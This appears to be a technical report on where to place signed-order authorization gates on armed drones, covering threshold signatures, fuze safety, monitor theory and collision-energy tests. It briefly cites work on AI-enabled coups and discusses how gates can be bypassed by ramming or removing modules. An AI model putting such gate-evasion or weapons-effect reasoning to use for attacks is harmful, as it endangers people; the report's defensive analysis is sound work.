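# When the vehicle is the weapon: which functions of an armed drone need a signed order

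## What a signed-order gate does and why it usually sits on the warhead

An armed drone is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a weapon or serves as one. Most armed drones fly, but boats and ground vehicles raise the same questions. As software takes over more of the steering and aiming, some engineers have proposed a technical check on who can order a drone to attack. Under these proposals, the weapon stays locked until the vehicle receives a signed order, which is a command with a digital signature. The vehicle uses the signature to check that authorized people sent the command and that nobody altered it on the way. The device or program that keeps a function locked until a signed order arrives is called a gate.

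The gate usually sits on the warhead, the part of the weapon that does the damage, typically an explosive charge with its fuze. The rest of the machine, called the platform, can still move without a signed order. A drone with a locked warhead can therefore still fly into something, and some drones attack only by collision. Designers of a signed-order scheme have to decide which physical functions to put behind the gate, and gating the warhead alone may not be enough.

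### How a signed order works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce one. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) sets out an unusually complete order of this kind. It is designed for robots that take their plans from a language model, and its main example is a hospital delivery robot, but nearly all of it carries over to a weapon. The order has thirteen fields. A few are bookkeeping, such as the mission number and a plain-language description of the task. Others specify who issued the order, which single robot may carry it out, which actions it permits, on which objects and in which regions, with what numeric limits (speed,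 force), under what conditions, and until when. Another field holds a nonce, a number good for one use only, so that an eavesdropper who records an order cannot replay it later. Another sets how many people must approve.

Software writes these fields in a fixed format, M, and puts a short tag in front so that the signature cannot pass for some other type of message. A hash function H then boils the result down to a short fingerprint, and the signer computes

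signature = Sign(secret key, H(tag ‖ M)),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. On board, the gate recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature, and tests the proposed action against every field. The rule is a plain "and": the action goes ahead only if check 1 passes and check 2 passes and so on to the last. One failure blocks it.

A valid signature shows who approved an order and that the text has not been changed since. It does not show that the order was sensible, and Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a signed order can still permit misuse if it is too broad. A signature also does not enforce the order; on a drone, the gate does that. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a human has authorized an AI agent to do, states explicitly that a separate mechanism is needed to hold the agent to the record.

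The number of signers also matters. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, partly because an AI workforce might be loyal only to its leaders. Human soldiers can refuse an order. Requiring several signatures restores some of that check, since a plotter would need accomplices among the other signers.

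The usual form is threshold authorization: an order counts only if at least t of n designated people approve it. With t = 3 and n = 5, someone who steals two keys cannot authorize an order, and the unit can still act if two signers are dead or out of contact. In general, the gate tolerates t − 1 stolen keys and n − t missing signers, so raising t gives more protection against plotters but leaves less room for missing signers. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) argues for such a quorum in instructions to drones on both grounds. The gate can count separate signatures, or the signers can use a threshold signature, in which each contributes a share and the shares combine into one signature for the drone to check. Both methods assume that the signers are independent. If three of the five officers do whatever the same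 general tells them, that general can get an order approved alone.

Suppose a commander wants drone 14 to drop one bomb on a fuel truck near a river crossing. Planning software fills in the order's fields: drone 14, one release, a box of ground 200 metres on a side, valid until 16:00, a fresh nonce, three approvals. The commander and two other officers each read the order on their own terminal and sign it, and it goes out by radio. Drone 14 is already most of the way there, because it needed no order to take off. Its gate verifies the signatures, compares the drone number, time and position with the fields, and checks the nonce against a list of used ones. The fields match and the nonce is unused, so the gate frees the release latch and sends the fuze an enabling signal.

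An hour later the same order would have expired, and drone 15 could not have used it. The box of ground in the order limits where the drone may release the bomb but not where it may fly, because this gate controls a latch and a fuze and has no connection to the motors.

### The fuze, and the two meanings of "arming"

The bomb is still not ready to explode. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, a briefing from the US Army's fuze management office, define a fuze as a device that controls "the initiation of a main charge". Its safe-and-arm device keeps the explosive from firing until set conditions are met. A mechanical version has a barrier between the small, sensitive detonator and the main charge, and the forces of launch or release help move it aside. An electronic version withholds the electrical energy the detonator needs. For the bomb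 from drone 14, the conditions might be separation from the rack and a few seconds of falling. The fuze arms only when the bomb is a safe distance from whoever launched it, and a sensor or timer then sets off the charge.

Redington (2024) recounts in *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and that their warheads were prone to going off by accident. To reduce that risk, designers in the Second World War began requiring two independent "environments", that is, two different physical signs that a real launch has taken place. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million, because the probabilities multiply. The current US standard, MIL-STD-1316, also sets one in a million as the highest acceptable chance of arming before launch. The limit loosens to one in 10,000 before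 the munition leaves its launch tube and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. NextGenDefense reports that the ESAD-50, a recent electronic device from a subsidiary of the Emirati arms maker EDGE, builds up a profile of acceleration, rotation and flight behaviour before it permits arming.

Small drones fit this scheme badly, because a quadcopter with a charge strapped underneath doesn't undergo the violent shock and fast spin of a shell fired from a gun. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new US guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes, written with lethal drones in mind, and a NATO counterpart due for ratification in September 2026. A remotely controlled fuze already depends on an outside command, so it is an obvious place to require a signature.

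The safeguards in the last few paragraphs, though, are all meant to prevent accidents. A thief who drops the bomb from the right height gets the same explosion as its owner. The signed-order gate adds a condition about who gave the command.

In drone software, "arming" means enabling the motors rather than readying a warhead, so even a camera drone arms before every flight. PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration*, a page in the manual of an open-source autopilot, describes three states. A disarmed vehicle has no power to its motors or other moving parts. A pre-armed one can move its flaps and ailerons while the motors stay locked. An armed one has full power, and its propellers may be turning. By default, the pilot arms the vehicle by holding the control sticks in a set position for one second. *Arming the motors*, from the manual of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, likewise describes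 arming as what "allows the motors to start spinning".

So the promise that a drone "cannot arm without a signed order" could refer to either the motors or the fuze. If it refers to the motors, the drone stays on the ground without an order, but if it refers only to the fuze, the drone may still take off, cross a city and dive at a crowd, although its warhead won't explode.

### The pattern set by nuclear locks

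The practice of locking the warhead goes back to the permissive action link, a switch inside US nuclear weapons that interrupts the circuits needed for arming until someone enters the right code. Early versions were mechanical locks with three-digit combinations, and later ones took codes of up to twelve digits. Some split the code between two people, which is the simplest form of threshold authorization. Engineers placed the switch where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart.

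In *When your security is too secure* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of these locks, traces the original order to weapons stationed abroad. He writes that officials in the early 1960s worried about American warheads falling into the wrong hands, either those of the host countries or those of Warsaw Pact troops who overran a base before its defenders could use or evacuate the weapons. A lock inside the warhead is the right protection against this because it goes wherever the warhead goes.

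Coded launch locks on missiles in the United States had a different purpose, which Bellovin writes was to control the launch officers themselves. An older safeguard required two people to turn keys several metres apart within a few seconds of each other, but by his account launch crews kept finding ways for one person to turn both. The launch lock held the missile in its silo until a code arrived from higher up. In drone terms, it was a movement gate, a gate on starting or steering the vehicle.

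If only the launch is locked, an intruder who gets the warhead off the missile has a live warhead. A rogue crew could still launch a missile that has only a warhead lock, but it would come down without a nuclear explosion. That would be a grave incident, and might start a war if the other side saw the missile coming, but the physical damage would be tiny compared with what the warhead could do. Locking the warhead is enough when it accounts for practically all the harm. When a drone carries a few kilograms of explosive on a fast or heavy airframe, the harm is split much more evenly between the explosive and the airframe.

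Conventional weapons engineering also favors putting the gate on the warhead. The fuze already has a point where designers interrupt the path to detonation, and review boards already exist to inspect it. SAE, the engineering standards body, drew its guidelines for weapons on uncrewed platforms from long experience with crewed aircraft. The pilot of a crewed aircraft is responsible for where it goes, so the weapon controls cover only the weapon. When there is no pilot, nothing in those controls governs where the aircraft goes.

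Modern production is another reason to put the gate on the warhead. The U.S. Army's *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* describes an electronic safe-and-arm device and a family of warheads that snap together "like Legos" and fit onto small drones, so a unit can change the warhead without changing the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) reports an industry effort to produce drone fuzes faster and to a common standard. A gate in such a module would be cheap to add and easy to inspect, but removing the module would also remove the gate, and the drone would fly exactly as before.

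Gating the warhead also has a practical advantage. It requires only one valid order in the whole flight, while a gate on movement requires one before takeoff and perhaps more along the way, possibly under jamming. Commanders have good reason to prefer a warhead gate if a movement gate might lose them a drone every time the radio drops out.

The gate does not have to sit on the warhead. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for a coded safety switch on lethal robots, put one switch on the aircraft and another on each missile it carries. Chepuri and Srivastava place their gate between the planning software and the controller, so that even a delivery robot needs authority from the signed order to travel down a corridor. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018) presents US design rules that require an uncrewed system to prevent unintended release of its weapons "or any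 other form of hazardous energy", which seems to include the energy of a one-tonne vehicle moving at speed.

### Three vehicles with the gate closed

From here on, this report assumes that the gate works, meaning that nobody has forged a signature, stolen enough keys, removed the gate or wired around it. Designers do worry about such attacks, which is why the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. But even a perfect gate controls only the functions behind it. The gate's coverage is the share of the vehicle's ways of doing harm that pass through it. The vehicle's residual harm is the harm it can still do with the gate closed.

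The first vehicle is a drone that drops bombs, like drone 14. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army develops standardized kit for armed drones* mentions that an Army center is extending Gunslinger, an aviation fire control system, to uncrewed aircraft so that they can target droppable munitions precisely. If the gate locks both the latch and the fuze, the bomb stays on the rack, but the drone can still follow people, film them, pass their position to an artillery battery, or crash into a windscreen. If the gate locks only the fuze, the drone can also drop the bomb as a dead weight. Still, most of the danger comes from the explosion, so a warhead gate suits this drone better than the other two vehicles.

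A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area and then dive into its target, destroying itself. If a gate keeps the fuze from setting off the warhead, the munition can still launch, search, choose a target and dive into it. It hits at full speed, carrying its battery or fuel and an unexploded charge that the impact or a fire might conceivably set off. The damage depends on weight and speed. A small electric model that one soldier can carry would do much less than a one-way attack drone, which is an uncrewed aircraft sent to crash into a target that is usually far off.

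The third vehicle is an unarmed, self-driving cargo truck. It has no warhead, so a warhead gate would control nothing it does. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) includes vehicles that deliver supplies to troops, and it lists unintended movement and vehicle collision as mishaps separate from the inadvertent firing of a weapon. A loaded truck can ram a checkpoint or drive into a queue of people. Someone can also hide explosives among the crates. These would have their own detonator, so the truck would only have to drive to the target.

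## What security and safety theory says a gate must cover

Computer scientists met the cargo truck's problem in the early 1970s, when many users began to share one machine and a lock on one route to a file did not block the other routes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the remedy complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wanted the check to apply during start-up, fault recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. On a drone, these situations would include a mechanic's bench test, the routine that flies the aircraft home when the radio link drops, and the restart after a software crash, all of which can turn a motor.

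Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that check authority once and store the result, which may go out of date. A gate that opens at takeoff and stays open until landing has this weakness. An expiry time in the signed order, such as 16:00, limits the problem, but circumstances can change before then.

### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) had examined for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share a computer if some of them were hostile. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every request goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely,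 because otherwise nobody could know whether it met the first two.

GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to test completely, and several teams of testers had already broken in.

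Whether every request goes through a drone's gate depends on what the gate is meant to control. If it is meant to control detonation, a warhead gate can meet the requirement, because the only way into the firing circuit goes through the gate. The same design fails if the gate is meant to control lethal force, because the autopilot can fly the airframe into a person without sending the gate a request.

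Under Anderson's rule about exceptions, any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and fully testable. On a drone with only a warhead gate, those programs would include the autopilot, the route planner and whatever software picks out targets from the camera image, and nobody is going to test all of that fully.

But the size requirement also counts against movement gates. A lock on a firing circuit can be tiny, while a gate on movement has to compare position, speed and time with the order, which takes sensors and more software. A designer who declares the whole autopilot to be the gate repeats the GCOS III defense. A small separate device between the autopilot and the motors, enforcing a few crude limits, is more likely to meet the requirement. Restricting what the vehicle can do also reduces what the gate has to check. Anderson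 reached a similar compromise for databases. The machines of 1972 could not safely let hostile users write their own programs, but they might safely offer those users a fixed set of queries.

### Harm as energy

Safety engineers arrived at much the same requirement by studying accidents. *Barrier analysis*, a technical report from EG&G Idaho, a contractor to the US Department of Energy, has investigators identify the energy present, the person or object it could harm, and the barriers between them. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a textbook chapter on a related method, describes an accident as an unwanted flow of energy that gets past inadequate barriers and does damage. An analyst who works this way lists every source of energy, including those in objects that nobody calls weapons.

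For a loitering munition, the list starts with the chemical energy of the explosive. The airframe also has kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, and potential energy, mgh, where g is the acceleration of gravity and h its height. Some of the potential energy becomes kinetic energy in a dive. The battery or fuel can burn. A warhead gate is a barrier only against the explosive's energy.

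Barriers can also be placed near the potential victims, such as concrete blocks in front of a checkpoint or netting over a trench. These work no matter who sent the vehicle, and a planner should count them. But they protect only the places that have them, and a drone can usually go somewhere else.

### The nuclear standard

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has developed barriers further than anyone else. It did so because of accidents like one in 1961, which Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One came down by parachute. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Small motors running on 28 volts from the aircraft operated many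 switches of this kind, so a stray wire could in principle set a switch that a crew member was supposed to set. Other safety devices sensed acceleration or altitude, which change in much the same way whether a bomb is dropped deliberately or by accident.

Sandia's engineers later tested circuit boards, wires and switches by burning and crushing them, and found that parts meant to block electricity could end up conducting it. The design rules that followed rest on three principles.

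Isolation means keeping energy that could cause a detonation away from the parts a detonation needs. Designers enclose those parts in a barrier, and the protected space inside is called the exclusion region. The barrier needs an opening so that the weapon still works when its owners want it to. The principle of incompatibility requires that the signal for that opening be one an accident will not produce. In Weaver's account, a mechanical switch called a strong link opens only for a particular complex pattern, which the weapon does not store, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. The last principle, inoperability, covers fires and crashes that no barrier can survive. A component essential to detonation, called a weak link, must fail before the barrier does, for instance by melting at a much lower temperature.

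Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, combines the three as "assured safety", which requires isolation to last until the weapon is permanently unable to work. This definition is useful because engineers can make sure the weapon becomes inoperable before isolation fails without having to predict the accident. The probability of a nuclear detonation before the crew sends its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each accident.

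Each of the three principles is difficult to apply to a moving vehicle such as a drone. *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles*, a Sandia conference paper, describes a search for principles that would work in other fields. The search found no new ones based on physical law, but it produced a broader definition of the approach.

An explosive needs energy from outside, which arrives through a few wires. An airframe's harmful energy is its own motion, and no barrier can keep motion out of a machine built to move. Designers can instead draw the exclusion region around people, as a zone the vehicle may not enter. Incompatibility is even harder to apply, because a drone flying toward a bridge to inspect it may receive the same steering commands as one flying to hit it until the last few seconds, so no distinctive signal identifies the attack. The signature therefore has to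 attach to something earlier, such as permission to start the motors or enter the area. Inoperability is also a problem, since a burnt-out nuclear weapon is a dud, but a drone whose motors fail at 300 metres falls. The cargo truck is safer in this respect because it can brake to a halt and stay there.

### Paths and cuts

A small graph makes the coverage problem exact. Take a loitering munition with four functions of its own: starting the motor, traveling to an area, diving, and firing the fuze. Add a fifth, the detonator of an added payload, meaning an explosive that someone has strapped to a vehicle not built to carry it. Three paths lead to a victim:

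- detonation: start → travel → dive → fuze → victim
- impact: start → travel → dive → victim
- added payload: start → travel → added detonator → victim

A set G of gated functions stops all three only if it is a cut, meaning that every path passes through at least one function in the set. In symbols, G is a cut if G ∩ P is non-empty for every path P.

| Gated functions | Detonation | Impact | Added payload | A cut? |
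|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuze | blocked | open | open | no |
| Dive | blocked | blocked | open | no |
| Dive and fuze | blocked | blocked | open | no |
| Travel | blocked | blocked | blocked | yes |
| Start | blocked | blocked | blocked | yes |

Gating the fuze covers one of the three paths. Gating the dive covers two but misses the added payload, which only has to get near its victim. Gating both the dive and the added payload's detonator would cover all three, but the attacker supplies that detonator and is unlikely to fit a gate to it. The remaining functions to gate are starting and traveling.

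The answer depends on listing every path. If the munition can explode in level flight over a crowd, there is a fourth path, start → travel → fuze, and a gate on the dive misses it. If another aircraft can carry the munition up and release it to glide, that path never uses the motor, so the start gate no longer blocks every path. Saltzer and Schroeder make this point about security in general, writing that to prove something cannot happen, one must have anticipated every way it could.

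The fuze gate is also more useful than the table suggests. When a commander signs an order for the munition to search a valley, the start and travel gates open. From then on, only the fuze gate prevents an unauthorized explosion, and nothing prevents a dive. A cut that works on the ground can therefore be lost in flight, so the designer needs one for every stage of the mission. This munition needs a travel gate that keeps checking during flight, probably with a fuze gate as a second barrier on the worst path.

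Two barriers on one path are worth having only if they fail independently, and Weaver notes that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. A fuze gate and a travel gate may well fail together if they run on the same processor or get their position from the same satellite receiver.

### What a monitor can stop

Computer scientists call a gate that keeps checking during flight a run-time monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system just before a forbidden one.

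He represents a run of the system as a sequence of steps, σ. The monitor must judge each run separately, without knowing the future, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. Formally, if σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, every run that begins with the first i steps of σ also breaks it. Rules of this form are called safety properties, a technical term narrower than the everyday word "safe".

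"No dive without a valid order" is a safety property, because once an unordered dive has begun, no later step can make it ordered. "The drone eventually carries out every valid order" is not, because a drone that has not yet carried out an order might still do so later. A gate can therefore withhold force, but it cannot guarantee that the authorized people get the force they asked for.

Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. One obstacle is defining the forbidden act. In his example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the designer must find every way of sending a message, including ones buried deep in the system. If a drone's designers define "attack" as "the fuze fires", a monitor that works perfectly could still let the drone ram a bus.

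The other obstacle is that a monitor must be able to stop the thing it monitors. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into a general theory. They divide actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. One example rule forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by detecting the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking any login until the time is up. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of every request. A monitor cannot enforce this, because the step that breaks the rule is a clock tick, which it can observe but not block. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule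 only if it can catch each violation at a step it can prevent.

A collision resembles the tick. An accelerometer can register the impact, but no signature check can stop it once the vehicle is too close and too fast to turn away. The rule "hit nobody without a signed order" is therefore not enforceable as it stands. A gate that can override the steering can instead enforce "do not pass the point of no return on a collision course without a signed order", because steering takes the vehicle past that point.

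The substitute rule is stricter than the original. Schneider observes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but forbids some harmless behavior. Under the stricter rule, for example, a pilot could not pull up late over a ridge, even if the pull-up would have worked. Basin and colleagues say a mechanism should leave permitted behavior alone, a property they call transparency. Soldiers will want to switch off a gate that keeps turning their aircraft away from harmless flights.

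Halting a program is usually enough, but halting an autopilot leaves an aircraft in the air with nobody flying it. Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as much the same as halting, though only replacement works for an aircraft. The gate must therefore refuse a step by substituting a turn or a climb.

### The last controllable point

How early the gate must refuse follows from the physics of a turn. An aircraft turning at constant height banks by an angle φ, which tilts its lift, L, to one side. The upright part of the lift holds up the weight, and the sideways part pulls the aircraft round a circle of radius r:

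L cos φ = mg
L sin φ = mv²/r

Dividing the second line by the first removes both the lift and the mass:

tan φ = v²/(gr), so r = v²/(g tan φ).

At 50 m/s (180 km/h) and 45° of bank, tan φ is 1 and r is 2,500/9.81, or about 255 metres. An aircraft flying straight at a long wall has to turn through 90° before it stops getting closer, and it moves forward by r during that turn. The last controllable point for this speed, bank and target is therefore about 255 metres from the wall, and an aircraft that starts its turn any later hits it.

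The check also takes time. If the gate needs one second to find no valid order, override the autopilot and roll the aircraft into its bank, the aircraft covers another 50 metres. The gate therefore has to begin about 305 metres out, or six seconds before impact. A fuze gate has much more time, because it can still refuse just before the fuze fires.

Speed matters most, because the turn radius grows with its square. At 100 m/s the radius is just over a kilometre. Banking more steeply, at 60°, reduces a 255-metre radius to about 147 metres, but the wings then have to carry twice the aircraft's weight, which a cheap airframe may not withstand. A narrow target is easier to miss. To move sideways by a distance w, an aircraft with turn radius r needs √(2rw − w²) of forward distance, or about 71 metres when w is 10 metres and r is 255 metres. Moving that far sideways could avoid a person in a field,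 but not a crowd that fills a square.

Loitering munitions dive, and they lose more height while pulling out. If the pull-out follows an arc with the same 255-metre radius, levelling off takes 255 metres of height from a vertical dive and about half that from a 60° dive. For a truck, the relevant distance is the braking distance, v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 20 m/s, with firm braking at 5 m/s², this is 40 metres, plus the distance the truck covers before the brakes take effect.

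All these figures assume that the target stays still and that the gate has its correct location. The gate can't protect someone who steps into the vehicle's path after the vehicle has passed the last controllable point, or anyone the sensors have missed. A gate that uses a map of forbidden zones avoids the problem of missing people because it doesn't have to recognize anyone, but each zone then needs a margin at least as wide as the vehicle's turn.

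### Safe and authorized

Sandia's unique signal, like the safeguards in an ordinary fuze, does not check who is using the weapon. Donnell lists safety and use control as separate parts of Sandia's work, and drones need the same separation. Chepuri and Srivastava define safety and authorization as independent tests for robots in general, so an action can pass either one and fail the other.

Checking that an action is authorized is different from checking that it is safe. If three officers sign an order to strike a fuel truck parked beside a school, the strike is authorized but very unsafe, and a signature check would allow it. If a drone with no order flies a smooth, legal route over open country and comes home, the flight is unauthorized even though it harmed nobody, and collision avoidance would not have stopped it.

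Many vehicles already have collision-avoidance software, but it works as a gate only if the operator cannot turn it off without a signed order. A loitering munition is designed to hit its target, so the software must be suspended for the attack, and that suspension is a sensible place to require the signature.

### Whether a physical system can comply

An engineer might reply that complete mediation is an ideal from software that no physical system meets, because someone can always push a truck down a hill and a wing can break off.

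Much of this is right, and the strictest practitioners say so. Donnell writes that whatever barrier the designer chooses, "there is always some leakage", and Weaver writes that no barrier can survive every accident. Even the nuclear standard was adopted slowly. In 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended their design, only half the weapons in the US stockpile had it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, and that a designer who breaks one should make sure the resulting trouble is "accounted for or is unimportant".

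A leaky barrier still differs from no barrier. Sandia's engineers decide how much leakage they can allow and design to that figure. A warhead gate provides no barrier against someone flying the drone itself into a target, so improving the gate does nothing to prevent that.

Whether that matters depends on how much harm the open path can do. A rough measure is the sum of p × h over all the paths, where h is the harm at the end of a path and p is the chance that an unauthorized attempt gets through. Suppose detonation would do 1,000 units of harm and impact 1. With no gate, the total is 1,001. A fuze gate that fails once in a thousand attempts reduces it to 2. A gate a thousand times better reduces it to 1.001, but no fuze gate can bring it below 1. If detonation would do only 5 times the harm of impact, even a perfect fuze gate leaves a sixth of the total in place.

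The sum overstates how well a warhead gate protects against a real opponent, because it treats attempts as randomly distributed among the paths. Anderson's malicious user looks for the path without a check. Someone who has stolen a loitering munition and finds the fuze locked can still ram a target with it, so the residual harm is whatever damage the airframe can do.

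## How much harm a vehicle can do with its warhead locked: tests and calculations

The damage an airframe can do depends largely on its kinetic energy, ½mv². Doubling the mass doubles the energy, and doubling the speed quadruples it. A 1 kg drone flying at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has ½ × 1 × 15², or about 110 joules, of kinetic energy. A 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from a fourth-floor window lands with about the same energy.

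Much of the research on how a drone's impact affects a person comes from civil aviation, where regulators had to decide which drones may fly over people who never agreed to the risk. They worry about drones that fall when a motor fails. The physics is the same when someone steers a drone with a locked warhead into a pedestrian, although the speed and aim may differ.

### The American limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set injury limits for flights over people in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), a rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less need no injury test. A heavier drone qualifies for Category 2 only if a collision with it would injure someone less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules,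 but bans flights over open-air crowds. Drones in all three groups must also have no exposed rotors that would cut skin, because a spinning blade can injure someone even when the drone is barely moving. A fourth category covers drones with an airworthiness certificate.

Both limits apply to the injury, and a drone passes on only part of its energy because it bends, breaks or glances off. The 1 kg drone is therefore not necessarily over the limits, even though its 110 joules seems far too high. In an extreme comparison from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Was There an Oops in the Proposed Ops Over People Rules?*, a piece of steel had a 99 to 100 percent probability of causing a head injury, while a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, had a 0.01 to 0.03 percent probability at the same weight and speed.

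The limits come from safety standards for missile ranges and space launches, where the danger is falling metal debris. An advisory committee had instead suggested capping the chance that an impact would cause a "serious" injury, level 3 on a six-point scale from car-crash medicine, at 1 percent for one category and 30 percent for the next (FAA 2019, proposed rule). Manufacturers and researchers complained that the debris figures were too strict for flexible drones. The FAA replied that comparing injuries rather than energies already made allowance for their flexibility.

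Both limits were still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), the government's online text of the rule. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a much broader rule that would permit routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. The proposal covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), according to the trade site DroneXL (2026), and would allow flights over people, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A 600 kg aircraft flying at 30 m/s is dangerous even without a warhead, because it has 270,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 2,400 times as much as the 1 kg drone.

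### What the crash tests found

The FAA drew on tests by ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drone safety for the agency. *Task A14* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) describes how four universities divided the work. One team cut the motors of flying drones to measure how fast and at what angle they fell. Researchers then fired or dropped drones at crash-test dummies and at a simpler rig with only a dummy's head and neck. Others struck human cadavers to find out whether the injury formulas for dummies, which come from car crashes, also hold for drones. The test objects weighed between 0.34 and 6 kg and included quadcopters, foam fixed-wing aircraft, loose batteries and blocks of wood.

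The cadaver tests included 33 drone impacts on four bodies, at 9 to 22 m/s and roughly 80 to 280 joules. Only one impact broke a bone, when a Phantom 3 of about 1.2 kg, travelling at 22 m/s with about 270 joules, caused a 13 cm fracture of the forehead. The researchers classed this as a moderate injury and saw no serious ones.

To compare a drone with a rigid object, the researchers used measures such as the head injury criterion, or HIC:

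HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between the times t₁ and t₂. The analyst picks the two times, at most 15 milliseconds apart, that give the highest result. The power of 2.5 makes a short, hard blow count for more than a long, gentle push. American car-safety rules set the limit at 700. In the dummy tests, a wooden block with 11 foot-pounds of energy produced a result of about 590, and one with 25 foot-pounds produced about 1,330.

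The FAA then worked out how much energy a Phantom 3 needed to reach the same scores. In one orientation, it needed 130 foot-pounds (176 joules) to match the lower limit and 220 (298 joules) to match the higher one. For a 1.2 kg drone, those energies correspond to speeds of about 17 and 22 m/s. A 1 kg drone of similar construction flying at 15 m/s would therefore stay within the lower limit on this measure.

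The scores also cast some doubt on the complaint that the limits are too strict. Arterburn and colleagues put a 30 percent chance of serious injury at an HIC of 1,170, so on this measure the 25-foot-pound limit is looser than the committee's proposal. But the formula fits drones poorly. It gave five of the cadaver impacts a better than 85 percent chance of fracturing the skull, so there should have been at least four fractures, but the whole series produced only one.

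These results don't show that a small drone is harmless. A cadaver cannot show concussion, and most of the drone impacts were hard enough to cause one according to the formulas from football and car crashes. Small differences in aim also affected the results. In one pair of tests, a 9° change in pitch and a two-inch offset reduced the acceleration of the head by 73 percent. With four bodies and many combinations of drone and angle, the researchers drew few firm conclusions about the risk. They also tested only the speeds of failing drones, and many attack drones fly much faster.

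Designers can use the tests to set a speed limit. A test method from ASTM, a standards body, is based partly on the ASSURE work and finds the highest impact energy that keeps a given drone within an injury threshold. A drone of mass m reaches that energy, E, at a speed of √(2E/m). A movement gate could keep a light drone below that speed until a signed order arrived, which would limit the harm from a collision without grounding the aircraft.

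### Collisions with aircraft

A slow drone can do serious damage to a fast-moving object, because the energy of the collision depends on how fast the two approach each other. If an airliner at 130 m/s hits a hovering 1.2 kg drone, the drone's kinetic energy relative to the airliner is about 10,000 joules, compared with 135 joules when the same drone hits a standing person at 15 m/s.

ASSURE's *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* examined simulated collisions of two quadcopters and two fixed-wing drones, weighing 1.2 to 3.6 kg, with a commercial transport jet and a business jet. Transportation Today reports that some collisions did no damage, while in others the drone penetrated the aircraft. Damage was lightest on the windshields and heaviest on the horizontal stabilizers, the small wings at the tail. A drone did more damage than a bird of the same weight at the same speed, probably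 because its motors and battery are hard.

These were computer simulations, but Arterburn and colleagues mention that engineers calibrated the drone models against high-speed impacts. The evaluation concerned structural damage, and a hole in a tail surface does not necessarily bring down an airliner. Later work by ASSURE extends to helicopters and light aircraft. A drone with almost no energy of its own can be dangerous in the wrong place, so a speed limit would do little to protect an approach path to a runway. A signed-order gate there would have to control where the drone may fly.

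### Four vehicles compared

The same formula works for much larger vehicles. The table uses round figures for mass and speed, and the convention that a kilogram of TNT releases 4.184 million joules.

| Vehicle | Kinetic energy | Warhead energy | Warhead energy ÷ kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg drone at 15 m/s | 110 joules | none | – |
| 200 kg one-way attack drone at 185 km/h | 260,000 joules | 210 million joules (50 kg of TNT) | about 800 |
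| 20-tonne truck at 50 km/h | 1.9 million joules | none | – |
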